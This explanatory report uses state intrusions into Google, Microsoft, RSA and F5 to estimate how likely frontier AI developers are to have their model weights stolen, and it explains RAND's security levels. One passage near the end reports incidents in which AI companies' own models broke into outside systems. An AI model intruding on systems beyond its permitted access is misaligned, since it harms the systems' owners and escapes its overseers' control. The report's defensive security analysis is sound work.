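# State intrusions into major technology companies and what they imply for AI developers

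## What a base rate of state intrusions can tell us about AI developers

Governments break into companies' computer networks to steal secrets, and they regularly target technology companies. Google, Microsoft and F5, which makes equipment that manages and protects network traffic, have each reported intrusions by hackers working for a state, though all three spend heavily on security. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the time, now face the same concern. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring from US intelligence to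 counter state espionage.

If states have broken into well-defended technology companies, how likely are they to break into a frontier AI developer, and how likely are they to steal its models? One way to answer is to examine the developers' defenses. Another is to count how often states have broken into comparable companies and use that rate as a starting estimate. Counting depends less on anyone's opinion of a particular company's security, but it requires finding companies that are comparable enough and knowing about the intrusions.

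### Base rates, priors and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined group over a defined time. Suppose a town has 200 bakeries, and its fire brigade records 30 bakery fires in five years. That is 30 fires in 1,000 bakery-years, or a base rate of 3 percent a year. An insurer who knows only that a bakery is in this town should start with a 3 percent estimate of its yearly chance of fire. This starting estimate is the prior, the probability given to an event before looking at evidence about the particular case.

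The 200 bakeries are the reference class, the group of past cases from which the base rate comes. The insurer had some choice about which bakeries to include. Suppose 50 of them have wood-fired ovens, and those 50 had 20 of the fires. Their rate is 20 in 250 bakery-years, or 8 percent. For a new customer with a wood-fired oven, 8 percent is the better prior, though it rests on fewer fires. If the insurer narrows the class again, to wood-fired bakeries less than a year old, there may be no fires left to count, which would be little evidence that new bakeries are safe.

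Suppose an inspector now finds bad wiring, which turns up in 60 percent of the bakeries that burn within the year and in 20 percent of those that don't. The finding is three times as common among the bakeries that burn, so it triples the odds of a fire. An insurer who began at 8 percent (odds of 8 to 92) moves to odds of 24 to 92, a probability of about 21 percent. One who began at 3 percent moves to about 8.5 percent. Their estimates still differ by more than a factor of two after the same inspection because they chose different reference classes.

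For intrusions, the unit of exposure is the firm-year, one company observed for one year. Large technology companies with big security budgets are the obvious reference class, and Google is both one of these companies and an AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are younger, so they have far fewer firm-years to count. Assessments of their security can be used to adjust the base rate for each company.

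The analogy has an important limit, because a fire brigade hears about nearly every serious fire, whereas an intruder tries to stay hidden and a victim who finds one may keep quiet. The detection share is the fraction of real intrusions that become publicly known. If it is one half, the true rate is twice the counted rate. For its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organization RAND interviewed about thirty experts, including government security specialists. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. They were describing targets of every kind, and the detection share may be higher for large listed companies, which must disclose some incidents. Even so, a count of public cases is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate of the true number.

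### What counts as a state intrusion, and how deep it goes

A state intrusion here means unauthorized access that a government, the victim or credible investigators attribute to a state or to people working for it. Attributions can be wrong, so it matters who made them and how confident they were. RAND cites Google and Microsoft to show that organizations can invest heavily in security and still suffer severe breaches. Its Google example is Operation Aurora, which counts as a state intrusion because the company traced the attack to China. Its Microsoft example is a theft of source code by Lapsus$, which does not count because Lapsus$ is an extortion group.

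Cases also differ in depth of access, meaning how far the intruder got. This can be staff accounts, internal code and documents, or the company's most closely guarded asset, the thing it can least afford to lose. One example of each:

- **Staff accounts.** In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had taken email from some of its senior leaders.
- **Internal code and documents.** In Operation Aurora, according to RAND, a targeted phishing campaign compromised trade secrets of Google and other leading US companies.
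- **The most closely guarded asset.** In 2023 a Chinese group, Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret that vouches for login tokens, to get into customers' mailboxes.

A tally that counts Microsoft's 2023 and 2024 breaches as one each omits most of what an AI developer would want to learn from them. In 2023, a foreign state could pose as any user covered by a key it had obtained. In 2024, Microsoft's first disclosure concerned the company's own correspondence.

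Shallow intrusions are also hard to count. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, described the SolarWinds attack to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The attackers slipped a backdoor (a hidden way in) into a software update that 18,000 organizations installed, then chose a little over 200 of them and planted further malware there. The attack had either 18,000 victims or a little over 200, depending on whether an unused backdoor counts as a breach.

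For an AI developer, then, three outcomes need separate probabilities: a breach of the company's network, access to its most closely guarded asset, and theft of the model weights. When the weights are that asset, and the theft begins with a breach, the probabilities multiply:

P(theft) = P(breach) × P(access to weights, given a breach) × P(copying them out, given access)

If, for illustration, intruders have a 20 percent chance of breaching a developer in a given year, a 10 percent chance of then reaching guarded assets, and a 50 percent chance of then copying out the model, the chance of theft is 1 percent a year. Using the breach rate as the theft rate would overstate the risk by a factor of twenty. The error would be small if intruders who get in usually get everything. Past intrusions into technology companies mostly provide evidence about P(breach). They include only a handful of cases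 on access to guarded assets, and very little evidence on copying out a file as large as a frontier model. The formula also leaves out thefts that need no break-in, such as an employee taking a copy.

### What model weights are, and why nobody can revoke a stolen copy

A trained AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers using huge amounts of data until the model's outputs are good. The weights and the architecture, a comparatively short plan for combining them, are enough to run the model. The weights of the largest models of 2024 already filled terabytes.

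Training an AI model costs far more than running it. Estimates that RAND cited in 2024 put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those prices are out of date. Model weights are worth stealing because a thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. A stolen weight file also gives its holder a working capability at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weight theft with the theft of a research idea, which a thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to exploit.

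A stolen password works only while the victim's systems accept it, so the victim can make it useless by changing it. Replacing a stolen signing key takes more work but has the same effect. But stolen weights run on the thief's own hardware, where no change to the developer's systems can affect them. As Nevo pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris, the developer's monitoring no longer matters at that point, because the thief isn't using the developer's service. The refusals trained into the model don't matter either, because the thief can remove them with further training, known as fine-tuning.

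Replacing a key stops an intruder from using it again but does nothing about the mail they have already read. Weights resemble that mail more than they resemble the key. The developer may not even know about the theft, because an advanced intruder can copy the weights and leave without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek notes.

Leading models have already leaked without help from a state. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

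A stolen model loses value over time because better ones keep arriving. When Rodriguez raised this as an objection, Nevo answered that its force depends on what the thief wants. The objection has some force in a race between countries, though a theft might still be worth years of progress to a country that is behind. If the thief wants to use the model for one terrible act, it makes no difference that the developer has a more capable model a few months later.

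### RAND's five attacker classes and five security levels

RAND's 2024 study sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that a developer would need in order to withstand it.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Who runs such operations | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1: likely thwarts them |
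| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; low-priority efforts by capable groups | SL2: likely thwarts most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely thwarts them |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely thwarts most |
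| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most |

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency can appear in several rows. The resources it commits against a company depend on how much it wants what the company has. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation.

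A developer at SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. RAND's benchmark for this level includes an insider threat program, software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, and two independent layers of security. The level does not cover routine operations by a leading intelligence service. Assessments have placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

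SL4 is the first level built to withstand states. A developer that reaches it can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers. The SL4 benchmark calls for isolated storage of the weights, hardware that caps how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security. A defense that stops most operations can still fail against repeated attempts, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year across all their targets. If a defense stops 95 percent of these operations and one developer faces ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent.

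RAND describes SL5 even more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states. SL5 would require eight independent layers and, except for models in production use, a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that achieving it would likely require help from the national security community.

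The experts behind the scale largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore based on informed judgment about what should work rather than on a record of outcomes.

RAND has extended the scale since 2024 without rewriting it. A June 2024 revision added acknowledgments and appendix material and corrected formatting. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. They reprinted the 2024 attacker classes and security levels, relabeled the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, and described their own scale as an extension rather than a replacement. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and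 colleagues, 2026), written outside RAND, uses the 2024 term SL5 for a proposed standard for AI data centers. The definitions are still current, but the judgments behind them are more than two years old, and RAND warned at the time that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. For example, one attacker class is defined as ten professionals with $1 million, and such a group becomes more dangerous whenever its tools improve.

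### The kinds of evidence

No single source supplies all the probabilities. An official inquiry can establish in detail how one intrusion worked and which defenses failed, including facts the company would not have volunteered. A company's disclosure shows that an intrusion happened and how deep the company believes it went, but it cannot cover what the company's investigators missed. Prosecutions and leaked documents can reveal intrusions that the victims never announced, so they are one of the few ways to check the share of intrusions that are detected. When several victims of one attack publish accounts, readers can compare how far the same intruder got against different defenses. The base rate comes from comparing the number of incidents with the number of companies at risk and the years observed. Security assessments of AI developers help show whether the rate should be higher or lower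 for them.

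## An official inquiry: the theft of a Microsoft signing key by Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a group that Microsoft describes as based in China, used the stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read the email of senior US officials. This is the best-documented state intrusion into a large technology company, because the Cyber Safety Review Board published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) after a seven-month official inquiry.

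The Board was a US panel of officials and private-sector experts, loosely modeled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. It could not compel anyone to cooperate, according to *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) by Greene, who led the team that drafted the order creating the Board. Microsoft cooperated anyway, providing briefings and written submissions from November 2023 onward. The Board interviewed 20 organizations, including victims such as the State and Commerce Departments; the FBI and the National Security Agency; and Microsoft's cloud rivals Amazon, Google and Oracle.

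This let the Board check Microsoft's account against what its customers and competitors knew. But most of the review's information about the inside of Microsoft's network comes from Microsoft, and the Board could not recover evidence that the company had never logged. The attribution has broader support. Microsoft recognized the group from the servers it used, and the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber defense agency, both judged the campaign consistent with a sophisticated state operation.

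### How a signing key and a login token work

When someone logs in to an email service, an identity system checks the password and gives the user's browser a token, a piece of data that identifies the user. The browser sends the token with each later request so the user doesn't have to retype the password. The identity system signs each token so that the mail server can distinguish real tokens from forged ones. It computes the signature from the token's contents and a secret number, called the signing key, and attaches it to the token. Any server can check the signature with a matching public key, but can't use that key to produce one.

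The mail server never receives the user's password, and it accepts a token if the signature is valid. A thief who has the signing key can therefore write a token naming any user the key covers, sign it, and open that user's mailbox. Choosing a strong password or changing it doesn't prevent this.

Microsoft meant to use two ordinary measures to limit the damage from a stolen key. The first was rotation, which means replacing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. The second was restricting each key to certain accounts.

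### An old key and a flaw in checking tokens

Microsoft ran one identity system for consumers and another for businesses and governments. The consumer system was more than 20 years old, and staff rotated its keys by hand. According to the Board, Microsoft had automated rotation in the business system and intended to do the same for consumers, but had not yet done so. In 2021 the company traced a major cloud outage to the manual procedure and stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. A 2016 key that was due for retirement in March 2021 stayed valid. Microsoft had no automatic alert for the age of its active consumer keys.

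Even so, the 2016 key should have worked only for consumer accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up a single place where their software could look up the public keys of both its consumer and business systems. But it did not adequately update the code libraries that applications used to check tokens, so some applications no longer distinguished a consumer key from a business key. One was Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations. Microsoft doesn't know when Storm-0558 noticed this flaw, but suspects the group found it by trial and error.

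The group could have read personal mail with the old key alone, but the flaw also let it open practically any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. The security company Wiz argued in July 2023 that the key might also have worked on other Microsoft and third-party applications that trusted its signature. Microsoft told the Board it was confident, based on its logs and its tracking of the group, that the intruders had used the key only on Exchange Online.

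### Six weeks of access

Microsoft dated the first access to May 15, 2023, but it may have begun earlier, because the company's standard logs went back only 30 days. The State Department noticed something odd on June 15 and called Microsoft the next day. By June 19 the department had established that intruders were in six accounts, including those of staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing.

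Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. On June 26 it realized that they were using tokens that its identity system had never issued but that were signed with a Microsoft key. The Board's timeline dates the invalidation of that key to June 24, two days before this discovery, without explaining the order. Once the key stopped working, the group almost immediately began phishing the same mailboxes, which is decent evidence that it had lost access to them.

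About a month passed between the first known access and discovery. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The Board counted 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Microsoft's earlier figure was 25 organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

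These numbers are small for a group that could open almost any mailbox on the service. Microsoft believes the group kept its target list short to avoid detection, and the Board thought the group had also prioritized valuable, time-sensitive intelligence. The number of victims therefore reflects the intruders' choices much more than the limits of their access, and it badly understates how serious the intrusion was.

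### How the State Department found it

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion made with the stolen key. The department's security staff had written a custom alarm, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi," that detected unusual access to mailboxes. The alarm depended on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium license.

Buying the log was not enough. The Board heard that few organizations analyzed it in any detail, because it produces so much data. The State Department's staff had three years' experience with suspicious mailbox access, and had used that experience to work out which applications normally accessed which mailboxes. The alarm was still ambiguous, since it had gone off wrongly before and the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated anyway.

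The Commerce Department had not bought the premium license, and it learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week after State's discovery. Microsoft first told Commerce that the intruders had entered the department's systems on June 21, then produced logs showing access from June 6. Commerce couldn't check for earlier access, because Microsoft had not collected the detailed log for customers without the license. British investigators had the same problem with victims in the United Kingdom.

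This is discouraging evidence about the detection share. CISA later re-created part of the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the premium log. Any victim with that log and the staff to study it could have found the evidence, yet State was the first of 22 organizations to notice. If State had bought the cheaper license, a foreign government might have gone on reading officials' mail for months, and this case might be missing from the public record, although Microsoft might have found the forged tokens later by some other route. A single case can't establish the detection share, but it shows that a very serious intrusion can come close to staying hidden.

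### How the group got the key

Nobody has publicly established how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key while Microsoft was creating it and that China broke the encryption with a quantum computer. For each hypothesis, a team tried to show how the theft could have happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. This work was still going on nine months after the discovery. Microsoft had no logs showing the key leaving its systems. The Board also left open whether the group had taken other keys.

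The most promising lead was an earlier intrusion. In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. Microsoft did not detect this when it gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the device connected to its network. The intruders captured one of the engineer's login tokens and used it to pose as the engineer between April and August 2021. They looked through internal documents, apparently for information about identity systems and the management of Microsoft's cloud.

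Microsoft thinks the 2021 intrusion probably led to the theft of the key, mainly because it knows of no other time this group got into its network. It has produced no direct evidence of a connection, so the group may have got in another way that nobody has found. If Microsoft is right, the intruders went from a staff account to a closely guarded key, and may have held it for about two years before anyone noticed.

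In September 2023 Microsoft published a more definite explanation. It wrote that a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021, and that a software error had let the key into the crash dump, a snapshot of the system's memory. Staff had then moved the dump to a less protected debugging network, which the engineer's compromised account could access. Microsoft called this the most probable explanation and said its technical investigation was complete.

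Soon afterward Microsoft realized that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but did not correct its public account. Early in the review it had described the errors in that account as "not material." It published a correction on March 12, 2024, more than six months after the original post and only after repeated questions from the Board. The correction kept a looser version of the theory, that unspecified operational errors had let the key leave its protected environment and the intruders had then reached it through the engineer's account.

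The Board objected that customers who believed the cause was known would also believe that Microsoft had fixed it. The episode is a reason for caution about company disclosures in general, because for six months Microsoft's public explanation of a major theft was one it no longer believed. Without an outside inquiry, Microsoft might have left that explanation uncorrected for longer. No later public account appears to have settled how the group got the key.

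### What other cloud providers had in place

The Board also asked the other major US cloud providers how they protected their identity systems. Several had safeguards that would have blocked or exposed the use of a stolen key, or reduced the damage.

| Safeguard | Effect on a thief | Microsoft's consumer system | Other providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic key rotation | A stolen key soon stops working | Manual and infrequent, then stopped in 2021 | Google automated it where possible |
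| Database of issued tokens | The server rejects tokens the company never issued | Accepted forged tokens with a valid signature | Google relies on this as much as possible |
| Separate keys for each customer | A stolen key opens one customer's accounts | One key covered all consumers and, through the flaw, organizations too | Amazon and Oracle give customers their own keys |
| A signature on each request | A thief can't reuse an intercepted token elsewhere | Anyone holding a token could use it | Amazon and Oracle sign individual requests |

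Some providers also put proprietary data into their tokens so that they can detect forgeries that lack it. The Board emphasized that at least one major provider already used each practice it was recommending, which shows that the practices are practical at this scale. They do have limits. For example, a provider can't use a database of issued tokens to protect outside services that rely on its logins.

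The other providers had learned from earlier attacks, possibly by the same people. The Board reported that industry links Storm-0558 to the 2009 Operation Aurora intrusions at Google and other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA. The evidence described in the review is weaker than that suggests, because Google's analysts had connected "at least one entity" tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind those attacks. Still, Microsoft could see that skilled intruders were targeting login systems without being sure who they were. The Board found that every other major provider had worked to address this threat in its designs, and that Microsoft had not given it enough priority.

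### Bad luck, bad management or a determined state

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred," and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. If so, the case may reflect Microsoft's own failings and have little bearing on better-run companies, including careful AI developers. Another possibility is that a determined state eventually gets into even leading companies, and that any inquiry held afterward will find mistakes.

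There are good reasons to blame Microsoft. The 2016 key would have been useless by 2023 if the company had kept rotating keys by hand, finished automating the process, or set an alert for old keys. Without the flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, the intruders couldn't have used the key to read mail at the State Department or any other organization. Microsoft's rivals faced the same kind of attacker and had built stronger systems. A Russian group also broke into Microsoft's corporate email only months later, which troubled the Board and led it to suspect that the weaknesses went beyond one old key.

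The finding that the intrusion was preventable is much better supported for the use of the key than for its theft. The Board could trace how the forged tokens worked and name the controls that would have stopped them. It could not do this for the theft, because nobody knows how the key was stolen. The Board did judge that Microsoft had protected the key insufficiently, but a company that rotated its keys well might have lost the same key in the same way and suffered little, because the key would have expired. The best-explained part of the case is therefore of limited use to AI developers, because it concerns safeguards that have no equivalent for stolen weights and doesn't show how the key got out, which is what developers would most want to know.

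The review's comparison of Microsoft with other providers also has weaknesses. It relies on what the providers told the Board about their own controls and reports no independent tests. Google overhauled its systems after an intrusion of its own. An inquiry into one breached company also can't show how many unbreached companies have made similar mistakes. Microsoft's mistakes were fairly ordinary: a postponed upgrade, a risky procedure that staff stopped using after an outage, a code library that did not distinguish between two kinds of key, and a compromised device that came with an acquisition. Fast-growing AI developers have probably made some similar mistakes.

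Estimating a base rate doesn't require choosing between these explanations, because the count includes companies with whatever mistakes they happen to make. If Microsoft and other companies were excluded because inquiries later found errors, the rate for the rest would look low, but it would be no use for judging the risk to a company whose security hasn't been inspected.

The errors matter when the base rate is then adjusted for a particular company. A developer that can demonstrate strong key management and careful checks on acquired companies has some claim to a lower estimate. Being unaware of any serious flaw is much weaker evidence, since Microsoft did not know about the flaw in Exchange Online until after intruders had used it.

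### Microsoft's response

Within about ten days of identifying the forged tokens, Microsoft had fixed the flaw, replaced other signing keys and begun issuing new ones from infrastructure it considered safer. In November 2023 it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program. After the Board's report, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to "Do Security" whenever security conflicted with another priority. Greene credits the Board with prompting one of the world's most valuable companies to take dramatic public action.

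By April 2025 Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into the program, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Rob Joyce, who sat on the Board as the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, saw real progress and described a significant effort to clear out old technology and improve basic security. A more skeptical review, *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, rejected the company's claim that the program was the largest such effort in history, noting that Microsoft had once halted development of its core software to work on security and had not done so this time.

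The latest progress report dates from July 2026. Three of the program's objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). The accompanying summary, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), gives some figures:

- Login methods that resist phishing protect 99.97 percent of pairings of users and devices.
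- The isolation of credentials across security boundaries has reached 98.7 percent.
- The company has shut down 1.4 million unused applications and added more than 100 new ways of detecting attacks in a year.

All this should make Microsoft harder to break into, though it's hard to say by how much. The figures are the company's own, and they measure safeguards installed rather than attacks stopped. High averages are only modest reassurance when intruders need just one neglected key, as they did here. An estimate based on Microsoft's past intrusions may now be somewhat too high for Microsoft, but attackers have improved too. Microsoft reports that they use frontier AI models to find and combine vulnerabilities faster than people could by hand.

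### What became of the Board

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of its advisory boards, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, as Axios reported in *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The official reason was "eliminating the misuse of resources," according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The Board was partway through a review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telecommunications companies, and never finished it.

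MeriTalk reported that Troy Edgar, then a nominee for a post at the department, called the dismissals a great idea and told senators that the Board would return "at the right time." In May 2025, four senators asked the department to re-establish the Board (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). Greene wrote that by September 2025 the administration had appointed no new members, though it had left the founding order in force.

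Greene would like the Board restored with some changes, including a limited power to compel cooperation. Microsoft answered the Board's questions voluntarily, but another company might refuse. Inquiries can also make companies more guarded. Greene recalls that during the response to Salt Typhoon, companies worried that CISA would pass what they told it to the Board. If an inquiry frightened victims away from the government, fewer intrusions could become known.

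Nothing appears to have replaced the Board so far, though there are proposals in Congress. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI companies' own models broke into outside systems, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with power to subpoena witnesses (Johnson, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, 2026). In November, a bipartisan bill proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). Markey's board would mainly investigate attacks by AI agents, so it might not cover a case like Storm-0558's, in which people used a stolen key.

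## What companies disclosed themselves: Google, RSA, Microsoft and F5

Official inquiries like the one into Storm-0558 are rare. For most state intrusions, the public record consists of the victim's own statements and whatever journalists and officials add later. Between 2010 and 2025, Google, the security company RSA, Microsoft and F5 each announced a serious intrusion into its own systems. In the older cases, enough has come out to compare the first announcement with later accounts, which gives some idea of how far to trust a recent announcement that nobody outside the company has been able to check.

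### Google and Operation Aurora

Google did not say how intruders got into its network in late 2009. On the day of the announcement, the security news site Krebs on Security named a flaw in Adobe Reader as the suspected cause, but Microsoft said two days later that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in the Internet Explorer browser. In April 2010, John Markoff reported in The New York Times that a Google employee in China had clicked a link in an instant message, which led to a malicious website. The intruders went from that employee's computer to the computers of a group of software developers at Google's headquarters in California.

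Google detected the attack in mid-December 2009 but did not say when it had begun, so its announcement does not give the dwell time (the time between an intruder's entry and discovery). Markoff's source described a raid of less than two days on one important system, though the intruders may have been inside the network for much longer.

In Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), chief legal officer David Drummond wrote that the attack had led to "the theft of intellectual property," without saying what the intruders had taken. He wrote that one of their main aims was to read the Gmail messages of Chinese human rights activists, and that Google believed they had failed. They appeared to have got into only two accounts, where they saw details such as the creation date and subject line, but not the content of any email.

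Later reports described a deeper intrusion. According to Markoff, the intruders had copied software from Gaia, the password system through which users logged in to Google's services. They did not seem to have taken users' passwords, but they could search the code for flaws. The Berkman Klein Center's *Aurora* reports that McAfee, a security company that studied the attacks, thought source code repositories were the main target at all the victims. In May 2013 Ellen Nakashima reported in The Washington Post, citing current and former US officials, that the intruders had also reached a database with years of information about US surveillance orders. China could have used it to learn which of its agents the United States had identified.

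None of this contradicts Google's 2010 announcement, but readers of that announcement learned about two subject lines and nothing about the login system or the surveillance database. Google may not have understood the full extent by January, and secrecy rules might have stopped it from discussing surveillance orders. The theft of code puts Aurora at the middle depth, which covers internal code and documents. If the Post's sources were right, the intruders also reached something close to Google's most heavily guarded asset.

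Google found the intruders itself and, while investigating, discovered that they had targeted at least twenty other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals. One of them, the software company Adobe, posted its own notice on the same day as Google. Adobe had learned of a "sophisticated, coordinated attack" on January 2 and had no evidence that the attackers had compromised any sensitive information. An Adobe spokesperson first told Krebs on Security that the attack was unrelated to the one on Google, then said the same evening that the two appeared to be related.

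Few of the twenty other companies ever came forward. Google wrote only that the attackers had targeted them, so some may have lost nothing. If the attackers got into ten of them, and two or three of those ten said so publicly, then outsiders learned of only 20 or 30 percent of the break-ins, and only because Google took what it called the "unusual step" of describing the campaign.

Google wrote that the attack originated in China but did not directly accuse the Chinese government, although the Berkman Klein Center later summarized its position as an accusation. Google implied that the government was responsible by pointing to the activists and by announcing, in the same post, that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant leaving the country. The US officials who spoke to the Post in 2013 treated the intrusion as Chinese espionage. These are good grounds for counting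 Aurora as a state intrusion, though weaker than a formal government finding.

Google said in January 2010 that it had already improved its infrastructure, but the biggest change took years. Like most companies, Google had treated its internal network as safer than the internet, so a computer inside could reach systems that an outside computer couldn't. Intruders who controlled an employee's computer could reach those systems too. In a 2014 paper, Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer of Google described the replacement, BeyondCorp, which gives no extra access to computers on the office network. Every request to an internal application passes through a gateway that checks who the user is, whether the company manages the device, and whether that user should have access from that device.

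BeyondCorp makes it harder to get from one employee's computer to other teams' code, which seems to have been the crucial step in Aurora. It protects less against an intruder who controls a managed device while an authorized employee is using it. The redesign makes Aurora weaker evidence about Google's present defenses, but Aurora is still good evidence about companies that trust their internal networks.

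### RSA and the seeds behind SecurID

RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new number every minute. A user logs in with a PIN and the number on the token. The token computes each number from the time and a secret value called a seed, and the customer's server checks it by doing the same calculation with its own copy of the seed. Anyone else who has the seed can also compute the numbers. RSA kept copies of its customers' seeds and guarded them more closely than any other asset.

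The intruders got into RSA through email in early 2011. In a blog post that April, RSA's Uri Rivner wrote that they had sent a spreadsheet about recruitment plans to two small groups of employees. One employee found the message in a junk folder and opened the file, which exploited a previously unknown flaw in Adobe Flash. According to Rivner, RSA's security team noticed the attack in progress, but the intruders still stole data. He gave no dates for the entry or the discovery.

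On March 17, 2011, RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, announced in an open letter that intruders had taken information related to SecurID. He said he was confident that it would not enable a successful direct attack on customers, but warned that it might weaken SecurID as part of a broader attack. The letter did not mention seeds. Ten years later, after their confidentiality agreements had expired, former RSA employees told Andy Greenberg of Wired that the intruders had reached the server that stored the seeds and copied them. Ideally, this server would have been offline, but RSA had connected it to the network to supply seeds to customers. An analyst traced the stolen files to a hijacked server at a hosting company and tried to delete them, but the intruders had removed them seconds earlier.

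The defense contractor Lockheed Martin detected an attack on its network in May 2011. On June 6, eleven weeks after the first letter, Coviello confirmed that the attackers had used information stolen from RSA. Lockheed said it had stopped the attack before losing any customer, program or employee data. RSA offered to replace tokens for many of its customers, and its parent company, EMC, set aside $66 million that quarter to cover the cost of the breach.

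RSA executives said in October 2011 that two groups had worked together in the attack and that only a nation could have been behind it, but they did not name the nation. In March 2012 General Keith Alexander, director of the National Security Agency, told a Senate committee that it was China. His attribution is stronger than Google's because he spoke publicly as the head of an agency with access to secret intelligence.

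RSA's business depended on using the seeds, so it could not simply lock them away. AI developers have the same problem with model weights, which they must load onto the computers that answer customers' requests. Terabytes of weights take longer to copy than even a large number of short seeds, which gives defenders more chance to notice a theft. But RSA could make stolen seeds useless by sending out new tokens, although that was slow and expensive, and a developer has no such remedy for stolen weights.

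### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise

In late November 2023, the hacking group Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account by trying a few common passwords on many accounts, a technique called password spraying. The group kept the number of attempts low to avoid notice. The account did not require a second login step, such as a code from a phone. Through it, the intruders reached an old test application that still had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate network, and they used these permissions to open employees' mailboxes.

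In guidance for other defenders, Microsoft (2024) pointed out that its current policies would require a second login step if its staff set up the same test system again. Microsoft had not applied those policies to the old system. Similarly, the 2016 signing key that Storm-0558 stole was old and not covered by newer safeguards.

Microsoft discovered the intruders on January 12, 2024, after they had been reading mail for six or seven weeks. Its security team found them by reviewing logs of mailbox activity, using what it already knew about the group's habits. The State Department had discovered an intrusion in much the same way seven months earlier, but this time the victim owned the email service and had the logs.

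Microsoft (2024) announced on January 19 that Midnight Blizzard had accessed "a very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. The intruders first looked for information Microsoft had about the group. Microsoft said it had no evidence of access to customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. It added in a securities filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), that it had removed the group's access to the email accounts on or about January 13.

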